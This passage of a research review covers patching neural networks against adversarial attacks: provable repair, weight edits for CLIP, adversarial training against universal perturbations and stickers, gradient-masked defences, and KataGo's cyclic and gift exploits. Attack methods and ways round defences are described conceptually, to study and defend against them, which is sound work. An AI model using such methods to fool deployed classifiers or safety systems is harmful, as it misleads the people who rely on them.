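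The method also works for some infinite sets of inputs. The network is linear wherever the on-off pattern stays the same, so if its output is acceptable at the corners of such a region, it is acceptable everywhere inside. To cover every thickness of fog between a clear digit and a foggy one, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line between the two images and required the right answer at each point where the pattern changes. A hundred such lines produced 16,024 points.

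They compared this method with plain fine-tuning on three tasks. The first was to correct an image classifier's errors on 752 natural photographs that it usually got wrong. The second was to correct errors on 100 lines of foggy digits. The third was to repair a network in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because the network broke a safety rule on ten flat slices of its input space. The ranges in the table cover different layers or fine-tuning settings.

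| Task | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation (points) | Drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Provable repair | 100% | Not measured | 5.3 |
| Photographs | Fine-tuning | 100% | Not measured | 13.4 to 15.4 |
| Foggy digits | Provable repair | 100%, on whole lines | 42.9 to 46.0 | 2.4 to 5.9 |
| Foggy digits | Fine-tuning | 100%, on sampled points | 37.7 to 60.0 | 3.2 to 31.4 |
| Aircraft | Provable repair | 100%, on whole slices | 94.7 | 0 |
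| Aircraft | Fine-tuning | Worse than before repair | 95.8 | 11.9 |

Provable repair fixed the listed inputs, as guaranteed, and on the photographs it took under nine minutes, compared with more than an hour for fine-tuning. With the better settings, however, fine-tuning generalised more to new foggy digits and lost only 3.2 points of accuracy, though provable repair did better when there were just ten lines to learn from. The photograph result is for the best of ten layers. No repair was possible in two of the others, and repairing early layers did much more damage.

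Hsu and colleagues' own method, WARP, is a version of constrained repair for text classifiers. It treats the effect of a small weight change as approximately linear, solves for the best change, then recalculates and repeats until the model gets every listed sentence right by a set margin. Further constraints keep the model's answers on ordinary sentences from changing. WARP corrected every listed example. Its accuracy on new adversarial reviews was 69.0 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent for full fine-tuning, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell further, to 91.4 per cent. On the harder task, its accuracy on new adversarial examples was 44.1 per cent, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Without the constraints on ordinary sentences, general accuracy fell almost to zero.

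### Patching one slice of sky and checking another

An earlier experiment on ACAS Xu tested more directly how far a repair's effects extend. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, mapped the network's advice for every position of an intruder aircraft, with both aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading held constant. The advice was odd in some areas. For example, in one band of positions behind and to the left, it was "weak left", which would turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

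The researchers wrote three specifications for the map. "Pockets" removed isolated patches of strong turns, "Bands" removed the strip of bad left turns, and "Symmetry" evened out the boundary between strong left and strong right. They then changed one weight at a time, always choosing the change that satisfied the most requirements, and stopped after about five changes. They then redrew the map with both aircraft flying 50 kilometres per hour faster, a slice they hadn't patched.

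| Specification | Requirements failed on the patched slice | Requirements failed on the faster slice |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 0.4% before, 0.006% after | 0.7% before, 0.3% after |
| Bands | 0.4% before, 0.02% after | 0.3% before, 0.2% after |
| Symmetry | 11.5% before, 3.0% after | 11.1% before, 4.4% after |

All three patches helped on the faster slice, but the two that nearly eliminated the fault on the patched slice left much of it on the faster one. For Bands, about two-thirds of the failures remained, though the published percentages are too rounded to give an exact figure. The Symmetry patch also created a small new area on the faster slice where the network advised "strong right" instead of its earlier "weak left", which a developer who checked only the patched slice would have missed. The two slices differ only modestly in speed, and nobody chose the second one to make the patch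 fail.

### Editing one association

Sometimes a developer knows why a model fails and can correct the cause instead of just the wrong answer. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues did this in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) for an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. CLIP can mistake a teapot for an iPod if somebody sticks a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the teapot.

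The method treats a layer of the network as a memory that turns one internal pattern (a key, k) into another (a value, v). It uses a picture of a teapot with a word written on a note, and a copy with the note painted over in white. The key is the pattern that the written word produces just before the layer, and the value is the pattern that the blank area produces just after it. The method then changes the layer's weights from W to W′ so that, in the simplest case, W′k = v, and the network processes the word as if it were blank paper. The change is a simple one (a "rank-one" update), chosen to affect the layer's output for other keys as little as possible.

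One example was enough to correct all the errors in a small test set of labelled household objects. A stock photograph of a can opener with the word "iPod" typed across it worked equally well. Fine-tuning on the same picture also corrected many of the errors, but only with carefully chosen settings, and the model either began to associate the word "iPod" with whatever object was in the training picture or became worse at recognising real iPods.

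In a similar edit, Santurkar and colleagues taught a different classifier to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. The edit caused the classifier to misclassify three of 246 test images containing snow.

The edit generalises well from one example to the same attack on new inputs. But it targets only one word, and is not designed to stop an attacker who writes "toaster" on the note.

Language models can now make such edits themselves. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, a language model rewrote weights in small decision networks and removed all 16 faults it was asked to fix. In a test of about 420,000 requests, 14 of the repairs broke no correct decisions, and the other two broke 2 and 18. A much larger search, of about 20 million requests per repair, found that two of those 14 had each broken one decision, leaving 12 that had broken nothing.

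### Adding a module with a switch

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, leave the original weights untouched. For each known adversarial example, their system, PatchPro, adds a small extra network (a patch module) and an indicator that decides when to switch it on. The indicator checks whether an input lies in the region B(xᵢ, r), which contains every image that differs from the original picture xᵢ by at most r in each pixel. Inside that region, the output is

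F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x)

where N is the original network and Pᵢ is the module. To train the module, they use a verification program that calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong label's score could exceed the right one anywhere in the region. They adjust the module until that limit is below zero for every wrong label. If they can't get there, they split the region into smaller boxes and try again. Success proves that no image in the region can fool the repaired network.

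Chi and colleagues then attacked the repaired digit classifiers again, using a strong attack to search the neighbourhoods of the same pictures. Provable methods that correct only listed points, including Sotoudeh and Thakur's, had nearly always fixed every known example. But Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs withstood the new attack at most 2.5 per cent of the time, and the best of the other point-based repairs withstood it 12 per cent of the time. PatchPro's repairs withstood it every time. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also reduced the smallest network's accuracy by between 26 and 77 percentage points, far more than with foggy digits, whereas PatchPro did not reduce it at all.

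PatchPro's result is less impressive than it sounds, because a fixed rule would give the same guarantee without a module. Every image in a region should get the same label, and the developer already knows that label, so the rule could return it whenever the indicator switches on.

To protect other pictures, PatchPro switches on all the modules trained for the label that the original network predicts. In their tests, Chi and colleagues used the clean picture to choose the modules and kept them fixed while the attack altered the picture. A system in use receives only the altered picture, so if the attack has already fooled the original network, the wrong modules switch on. Chi and colleagues suggest detecting such inputs with a separate method. Using the clean picture may have greatly affected their scores. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 93.4 per cent for one network and 88.3 per cent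 for the other, exactly the same as without any attack, as would be expected if the modules mostly reinforced the label that the clean picture had received.

The modules have a more convincing use in ACAS Xu, where the faulty region is a broad set of flight situations rather than the surroundings of one picture. A single module per network corrected a safety violation in all 35 networks tested, including on 5,000 failures outside the training sample. It changed no other advice in the test set. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also removed the listed failures, but it changed an average of 89 per cent of the other advice. The method had zero drawdown in their own aircraft test, but that result evidently depended on the network and the rule.

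### What a repair proof covers

A proof about specific inputs covers only those inputs. If the developer proves that the detector finds the truck in the recovered photograph, the proof does not cover a copy of that photograph with one pixel changed.

A proof for a region covers every input in it, but the region may contain only a very small share of all possible inputs. The ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair only flat, two-dimensional slices of that space, because the number of corners to check grows too fast in higher dimensions. The proof doesn't cover the infinitely many situations between any two parallel slices. PatchPro's regions extend in every direction, but only as far as r. A new photograph of the same truck, taken from another height, would be far outside the region. For its larger image classifiers, PatchPro estimates the region from sampled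 attacks instead of calculating its full extent, so those repairs are not proven.

WARP guarantees that the label won't change as long as the model's internal representation of a sentence stays within a certain distance of where it started. But an attacker changes words, and swapping one word may move the representation a little or a lot. In tests with random changes, the label first changed at 25 to 400 times the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee is very conservative, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random.

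Even within the region of inputs it covers, a proof applies only to a mathematical description of the network. The certificates in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), for example, assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds its results. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. If the proof was done before the rounding, the developer has to check that it still holds for the rounded weights.

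The same work helps explain why no tool offers a small repair with a broad guarantee. It considers how to change at most k weights so that the network behaves correctly on an entire region of inputs. If each weight can take only a limited set of values, this problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which is widely believed to contain problems harder than the NP-complete ones, and the paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in that class. Intuitively, repair is hard because a single change must work for every input an attacker could choose from the region. Existing methods make the problem manageable by changing only one layer, covering only a thin slice or small neighbourhood of inputs, or guaranteeing correct behaviour only on a list of inputs.

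## Generalisation to new attacks in image recognition

A proof about a patch covers only certain inputs, so researchers attack the patched model again to learn how it handles others. They have done this most often with image classifiers, because the attacks need little computation and most laboratories use the same few image datasets.

### One pattern for most pictures

An ordinary adversarial example works on one picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that an attacker can also compute a single faint pattern, v, that fools a network on most pictures. Such a universal perturbation meets two conditions:

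‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The limit ξ keeps the pattern faint, and 1 − δ is the lowest acceptable fooling rate, which is the share of pictures whose label the pattern changes. The method goes through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the method finds the smallest further change that would, adds it to the pattern, and pulls the result back inside the limit. With no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the patterns fooled six well-known networks on 78 to 94 per cent of new pictures. A pattern computed for VGG-19, one of the six, also fooled each of the other five on more than half of the pictures.

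The researchers then tried to patch a network called VGG-F. They computed ten patterns, added one at random to about half of the training pictures, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new pattern computed against the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2 per cent, down from 93.7 per cent before the patch. They repeated the procedure with ten new patterns computed on the retrained network, and the rate rose to 80.0 per cent. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2 per cent. This was a proper test of a re-optimised attack, because the attacker had full access to the network and computed the new pattern after the patch, and the patch mostly failed to stop it.

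Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test why repetition didn't help, but one reason is probably the number of patterns available. They obtained five patterns for the same network just by shuffling the order of the pictures, and these had almost nothing in common (a similarity of at most 0.1, where 1 means identical apart from strength). Ten patterns are a small sample of those available. The fixed pool may also have been a problem, because the network had five passes to adjust to the same ten patterns while nobody searched for weaknesses in its new weights. The second pool apparently contained no patterns from the first, so nothing stopped the network from losing what it had gained.

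Later results support the suspicion about the fixed pool. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, used a single pattern and adjusted it after every small batch of training pictures, so that it always targeted the network's current weights. They trained the AlexNet network this way on ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Against a newly computed pattern, it classified 42.0 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 3.9 per cent for an ordinarily trained AlexNet. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 56.4 to 49.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 9.2 to 91.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The retrained AlexNet also withstood patterns computed by the 2016 method, which its training had not used.

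The two studies are hard to compare because Shafahi and colleagues trained from scratch for 90 passes, used a different network, and measured accuracy instead of the fooling rate. Still, their networks withstood a re-optimised attack, so such attacks don't always succeed. The protection depends on the attacker using one pattern for all pictures. Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet model that could resist changes this large when the attacker computed a separate change for each picture.

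### Printed patterns in the worst place

An attacker using a printed adversarial pattern can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but the pattern covers only part of the picture. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained networks on pictures, half of which had an adversarial square near the edge, covering about 6 per cent of the area. At each of 25 steps, their attack adjusted the square's contents, tested a two-pixel move in each direction, and kept the move that increased the network's error most.

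They then ran new attacks on every trained network, using up to 1,000 steps and 33 attempts per picture, and counted a picture as an error if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of German traffic signs.

| Squares used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
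| Random contents | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, one fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, worst position | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

This is some of the best evidence in favour of retraining. The attacker had full access and used far more computation than the attack used in training, yet retraining cut errors on traffic signs from nearly 99 to under 11 per cent without reducing clean accuracy.

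The network trained on squares in one fixed position did much worse. It misread only 3.0 per cent of signs when the square stayed in that position, but 93.9 per cent when the attacker could move it. A developer who tested only the original position would have concluded that the patch worked.

The length of the attack's search also changes the result a great deal. Rao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed squares, with three attempts per picture. Its error was 18.1 per cent with 100 steps per attempt and 57.2 per cent with 1,000. The 45.1 per cent in the table might also rise with a longer search. None of these attacks could cover the centre of the picture.

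### Vax-a-Net and the recomputed sticker

Computing a printed pattern for large photographs can take several minutes, which is too slow to do at every training step. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) instead trained a second network, a generator, to produce round stickers in under a second. They then trained the generator and the classifier in alternation, so that each adjusted to the other's latest version. This took two to three hours for a finished classifier, and they report no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

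They tested the result with two attack methods not used in training: the sticker method of Brown and colleagues, and an earlier one of their own. They ran each attack against the defended classifier with a sticker computed on the undefended classifier, and again with a new sticker computed on the defended one. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures classified correctly under Brown and colleagues' attack, for the weakest and strongest of three classifiers.

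| Classifier | Area covered | Undefended | Defended, old sticker | Defended, new sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG-19 | 25% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

Few studies measure protection against old and new attacks side by side. The defended VGG-19 came close to its ordinary accuracy of 69 per cent against small versions of the old sticker. Recomputing the sticker lowered its accuracy by another 23 percentage points for small stickers and 35 for large ones. Much of the protection remained, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. New small stickers produced the chosen label on VGG-19 only 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent before the defence. For large stickers, the figures were 38.5 and 99.0 per cent.

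Only the search procedures of the two test methods were new to the classifier. Like the generator, both methods produce round stickers that can go anywhere in the picture, and they targeted the same ten wrong labels. Dai and colleagues distinguish an attack space from the procedure that searches it, and by that distinction these were re-optimised attacks rather than a new kind.

Gittings and colleagues also printed a sticker meant to make VGG-19 classify images as a pot pie, and took 126 photographs of it on or beside everyday objects. The undefended classifier labelled 84 of the photographs "pot pie" and identified the right object in 9. The defended one labelled 5 "pot pie" and was right in 71. So a printed attack can work well at close range, unlike RAND's patterns on the Jeep, and retraining can greatly weaken it. But they appear to have used the same sticker against both classifiers,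 so the photographs don't show how well a printed sticker would work if it were recomputed for the defended classifier.

### Training against several kinds of attack

An attacker who can't find a better sticker may try a different kind of alteration. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested how far protection against one kind of alteration carries over to others, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They limited the attacker in one of three ways: by the largest change to any one pixel, the total change across all pixels, or the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. The table shows accuracy under each attack, and against an attacker who picks the most effective of the three for each picture.

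| Trained against | Per-pixel limit | Total limit | Euclidean limit | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Total only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Euclidean only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training on one kind of attack gave almost no protection against an attacker who could switch to another. Training on all three raised the worst-case accuracy to 52.4 per cent when it used the strongest attack for each picture, and to 49.9 per cent when it averaged over the attacks. If the three kinds of protection didn't interfere with one another, a single network could have reached 71.8 per cent, the lowest score that the three networks trained on a single kind of attack achieved against their own kind.

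Part of the shortfall may come from a real conflict between resisting different kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh demonstrate this in a simplified problem with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label and many faint features that are each weakly related to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 faint features, each averaging 0.02 in the label's direction with random variation of about 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction, with a spread of about 100, so it is a good guide to the label. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.04 can move the sum from 200 to −200 but hardly affects the strong feature. If the attacker may instead change the features by a total of 2, the sum can move by only 2, but the attacker can use all of that change to flip the strong feature.

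A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands small changes everywhere but fails against one large change, while a classifier that relies on the sum withstands the large change but fails against the small ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for this problem every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. They add that real pictures are far more complicated, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

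The shortfall was smaller on CIFAR-10. A network trained on both per-pixel and total limits scored 61.1 per cent against the more effective of the two attacks, when the most that could be hoped for was 66.2. Some protection also carried over to other attacks. A network trained only on total limits scored 53.4 per cent against per-pixel changes. But a network trained only on per-pixel limits scored 16.4 per cent against changes with a total limit, and 8.9 per cent when the attacker rotated or shifted the picture.

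Attackers can also combine different types of attack. The best CIFAR-10 network trained on both per-pixel changes and rotations was 65.7 per cent accurate when the attacker had to choose one or the other. Its accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent when the attacker applied weaker versions of both together. On the digits, combining attacks in the same way cut accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. Training on each known type of attack is therefore not enough, even if no new types are invented.

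### Defences that obstruct the search

The digit networks had a second problem, which made them look more robust than they were. Most pixels in these pictures are black (zero), and the networks learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. This is a simple and effective defence against small per-pixel changes. An attacker with a different kind of limit can push a few pixels past the threshold, but PGD, the standard gradient attack, doesn't find these changes. A tiny change to a black pixel has no effect, so the gradient there is exactly zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

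Tramèr and Boneh noticed the problem because they also ran attacks that use only the network's final answer, not its gradients. A network trained on per-pixel changes had high accuracy against the gradient versions of the other two attacks, but its accuracy collapsed against the gradient-free versions. Researchers call this gradient masking, and anyone testing a patch can use it as a warning sign. An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so if the gradient-free attack does better, the defence has probably made adversarial examples harder to find without removing the weakness.

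Some defences deliberately make the gradient useless to an attacker. K-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values survive, so the output changes erratically and the gradient no longer shows an attacker which way to alter the picture. Adversarial examples still exist close to the original picture. In 2020, this defence had 18.5 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, a public ranking in which every entry is tested with the same set of attacks. An ordinary adversarially trained network from 2018 scored 44.0 per cent, though it had a different architecture.

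K-winners-take-all was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020. All had passed review at leading machine-learning conferences, and the team picked them to cover a range of ideas, before knowing which would fail. Nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. The team got past all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a comparable undefended network. They contacted the researchers behind each defence. One group didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

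The new attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. If part of a defence had no usable gradient, the team could substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the direction of each step. If a defence added randomness, they could average the gradient over many runs. Sometimes they used no gradients at all. In several of the original tests, the attack maximised a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the defence, so even a perfect search would have failed. Against defences that tried to detect adversarial examples, the team often succeeded by choosing a genuine picture from another category and altering the target picture until the network's internal values for the two matched.

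Several of the papers had also claimed that their method strengthened adversarial training. The team found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack had not made the network robust to a strong one. Since the team chose the thirteen defences for variety, the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general, and the team did not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. But the researchers who proposed these defences had tried to attack them and still overestimated their robustness.

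### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have improved since then, at least against the standard attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) now excludes defences that usually have zero gradients, use randomness or run their own optimisation while classifying, because these often only hinder the search for adversarial examples. In its main test, attacks can change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8 on the 255-point scale. The best accuracy under attack rose from 65.9 per cent in October 2020 to 73.7 per cent by May 2026, and the leading model scores 93.7 per cent on clean pictures. The attacks run afresh on each model with full access to it, so this is real progress against re-optimised attacks. Progress has slowed, however, as the leading model and the newest entries all date from 2024. The leading model still misclassifies about one picture in four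 under attack.

This robustness reduces accuracy on clean pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the loss for all 186 models in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, models trained to resist per-pixel changes were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. The ten most robust ImageNet models were on average 13 points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

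A high rank doesn't mean protection against other changes either. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points for ten of the ranked models when the test covers several measures of distance instead of one. Ordinary weather can be a problem too. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a standard network classified 74.4 per cent of pictures correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained ones managed between 22 and 39 per cent. (Averaged over many sorts of corruption, adversarial training does help.)

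Work that assumes new attacks will keep appearing is more relevant to patching. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests a CIFAR-10 network on four kinds of attack, introduced in turn: changes limited by Euclidean distance, slight warping of the picture, changes limited per pixel, and shifts in colour. In the simplest version, the researchers fine-tuned the network on each new attack alone. The table shows accuracy after each stage, with an improved procedure in the last row.

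| Latest attack in training | Euclidean | Warping | Per-pixel | Colour | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Per-pixel | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Colour | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour, improved procedure | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

The second patch stopped the warping attack, but the next two undid that fix. After three successful updates, an attacker could fool the network almost every time by reusing the warping attack.

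The improved procedure makes two changes. It keeps training on the older attacks, choosing more often those that the network handles badly, and it adds a penalty to the loss:

R = average over pictures of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of scores the network gives to the possible labels, and x′ is any version of x that the attack allows. The penalty discourages large changes in these scores under attack. The researchers reason that if no attack can change the scores much, the network's losses under different attacks can't differ much either, and they prove a bound of this form. Revisiting the older attacks accounts for most of the gain, since without the penalty it reaches 29.4 per cent against the best of the four.

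Retraining from scratch on all four attacks did slightly better, at 37.4 per cent, but took 61 hours. The improved procedure took 27 hours in total, including just over three for the last update. An organisation that has just learned of a new attack may well prefer a somewhat weaker patch within hours. On the study's other two image datasets, though, retraining from scratch had a clearer advantage in accuracy.

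The penalty also helps before anyone has discovered the new attack. With a strong penalty, a network trained only on the Euclidean attack scored 31.3 per cent against the best of the four attacks, compared with 1.2 per cent without it. The gain shrinks as the attacker's options grow. In a wider test with twelve kinds of attack, including simulated snow and kaleidoscope patterns, the best network trained on a single kind averaged about 52 per cent. Against an attacker free to choose the most damaging kind for each picture, the highest score was 8.4 per cent.

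## Patches to a superhuman Go program

If patching works well anywhere, it should work on KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Its failures under attack can't be explained by a lack of general skill, whereas those of image classifiers might be, since classifiers still make mistakes that people don't. KataGo's attackers also have few options, because on each turn they can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points. Anyone can teach a beginner to defend against the best-known attack. Tseng and colleagues add that Go involves no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attack, because every opponent is already trying to win.

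### A ban on early passing

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game ends when both players pass. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost, but under the computer rules KataGo used, an area containing enemy stones earns no points. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

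The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, when it chooses moves directly from its neural network's suggestions. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics card), or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues patched this by hand with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move anywhere outside territory it is certain to keep. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. Each was a new game, so the patch stopped the same attack on new inputs. It weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search. The patch worked this well because the whole exploit depended on KataGo passing, which it does not need to do until the end of the game.

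The researchers then ran their attack method again on the patched program. This time it needed 2,223 GPU-days of computation, more than a hundred times as much as before, and it found a completely different weakness. This counts as a new kind of attack under the four-level scheme.

### The cyclic attack

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has numerous chances to rescue the ring by capturing the small group inside it, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring and takes a decisive lead.

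KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out promising continuations and applies the network to the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The network greatly overestimates how safe these rings are. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The search helps only if it reaches the capture, because until then it relies on the same mistaken estimates.

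At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games, and in 95.7 per cent when KataGo also had the passing rule. Even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks virtually every time by capturing the inner group first. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on both research teams, learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

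### Training KataGo on the attack

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08 per cent of these games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, so that the network would learn how such positions turn out. They added more positions as online players found other versions of the attack, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

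This stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a patched network, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. KataGo's developers added positions from the newest attacks to its training in February 2024, after the first of these two networks and before the second.

| KataGo network | Attack | Level | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
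|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | Same attack, new input | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | Re-optimised attack | 4,096 / 100,000 | 47% / 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | Re-optimised attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | December's cyclic adversary, unchanged | Same attack, new input | 4,096 | 3% |
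| May 2024 | Gift adversary, unchanged | Same attack, new input | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | Re-optimised attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% |

The patches almost completely stopped the adversaries whose positions were used in training, but not later ones. Tseng and colleagues' headline figure is a 92 per cent win rate for the attacker against this defence, which must be for fewer than 4,096 visits, since more search lowers the rate. The attack on the May 2024 network builds a larger, oblong ring. A person would see it as the same trick and could counter it the same way.

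To encourage the search to find a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early copy of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. The resulting gift attack exploits a rule that forbids players to recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, as if KataGo could then take one back. The rule forbids that recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. A person would not offer the two stones, but KataGo does, even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids as part of its input.

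The gift attack becomes much weaker above about 1,024 visits. Pelrine's analysis suggests this is because the damage follows within a few moves of KataGo's mistake, so a moderately deep search will find it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. KataGo's developer later found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the training on rings probably didn't create this weakness.

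Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network, measured by training data, yet it lost more often to the newest attack. This doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo weaker, because the attack itself had apparently improved. The attack developed against the May 2024 network also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 per cent for the adversary trained specifically to beat that network. The earlier adversary did worse even though its last stage of training had taken 1,098 GPU-days, compared with 293 for the newer one.

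### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence, starting from KataGo's June 2022 network. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

In every round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the current adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. KataGo's training data still included games from every previous round, whereas the image network that lost its protection against warping had trained on each new attack alone.

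After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained the adversary again. It won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, so the paper's headline figure of 90 per cent must again be for a search with fewer visits. The defensive training had also reduced KataGo's ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network beat the final patched one in 66 per cent of games, although both were still far stronger than any human.

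The ninth adversary had learned from a long series of patched programs, which an outside attacker wouldn't normally have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final version.

| Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early adversary that didn't build rings | 81% | 4% |
| Original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% |

Both ended up using new, re-optimised versions of the cyclic attack. The results at 4,096 visits are the best evidence in the study that repeated patching helps. An operator who could run eight times as much search per move would have reduced the losses to about one game in twenty.

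However, the ninth adversary did work at high search settings, even though it had trained only against KataGo at 512 visits or fewer. An attacker might also find such an attack after a long period without progress. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues say they couldn't predict whether more training would have produced a similar jump for the two new adversaries.

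An attacker can also win games against a patched program without practising on it. The ninth adversary won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. That network and the one the adversary trained against came from different patching efforts but shared a weakness.

### The cost of a patch and of the next attack

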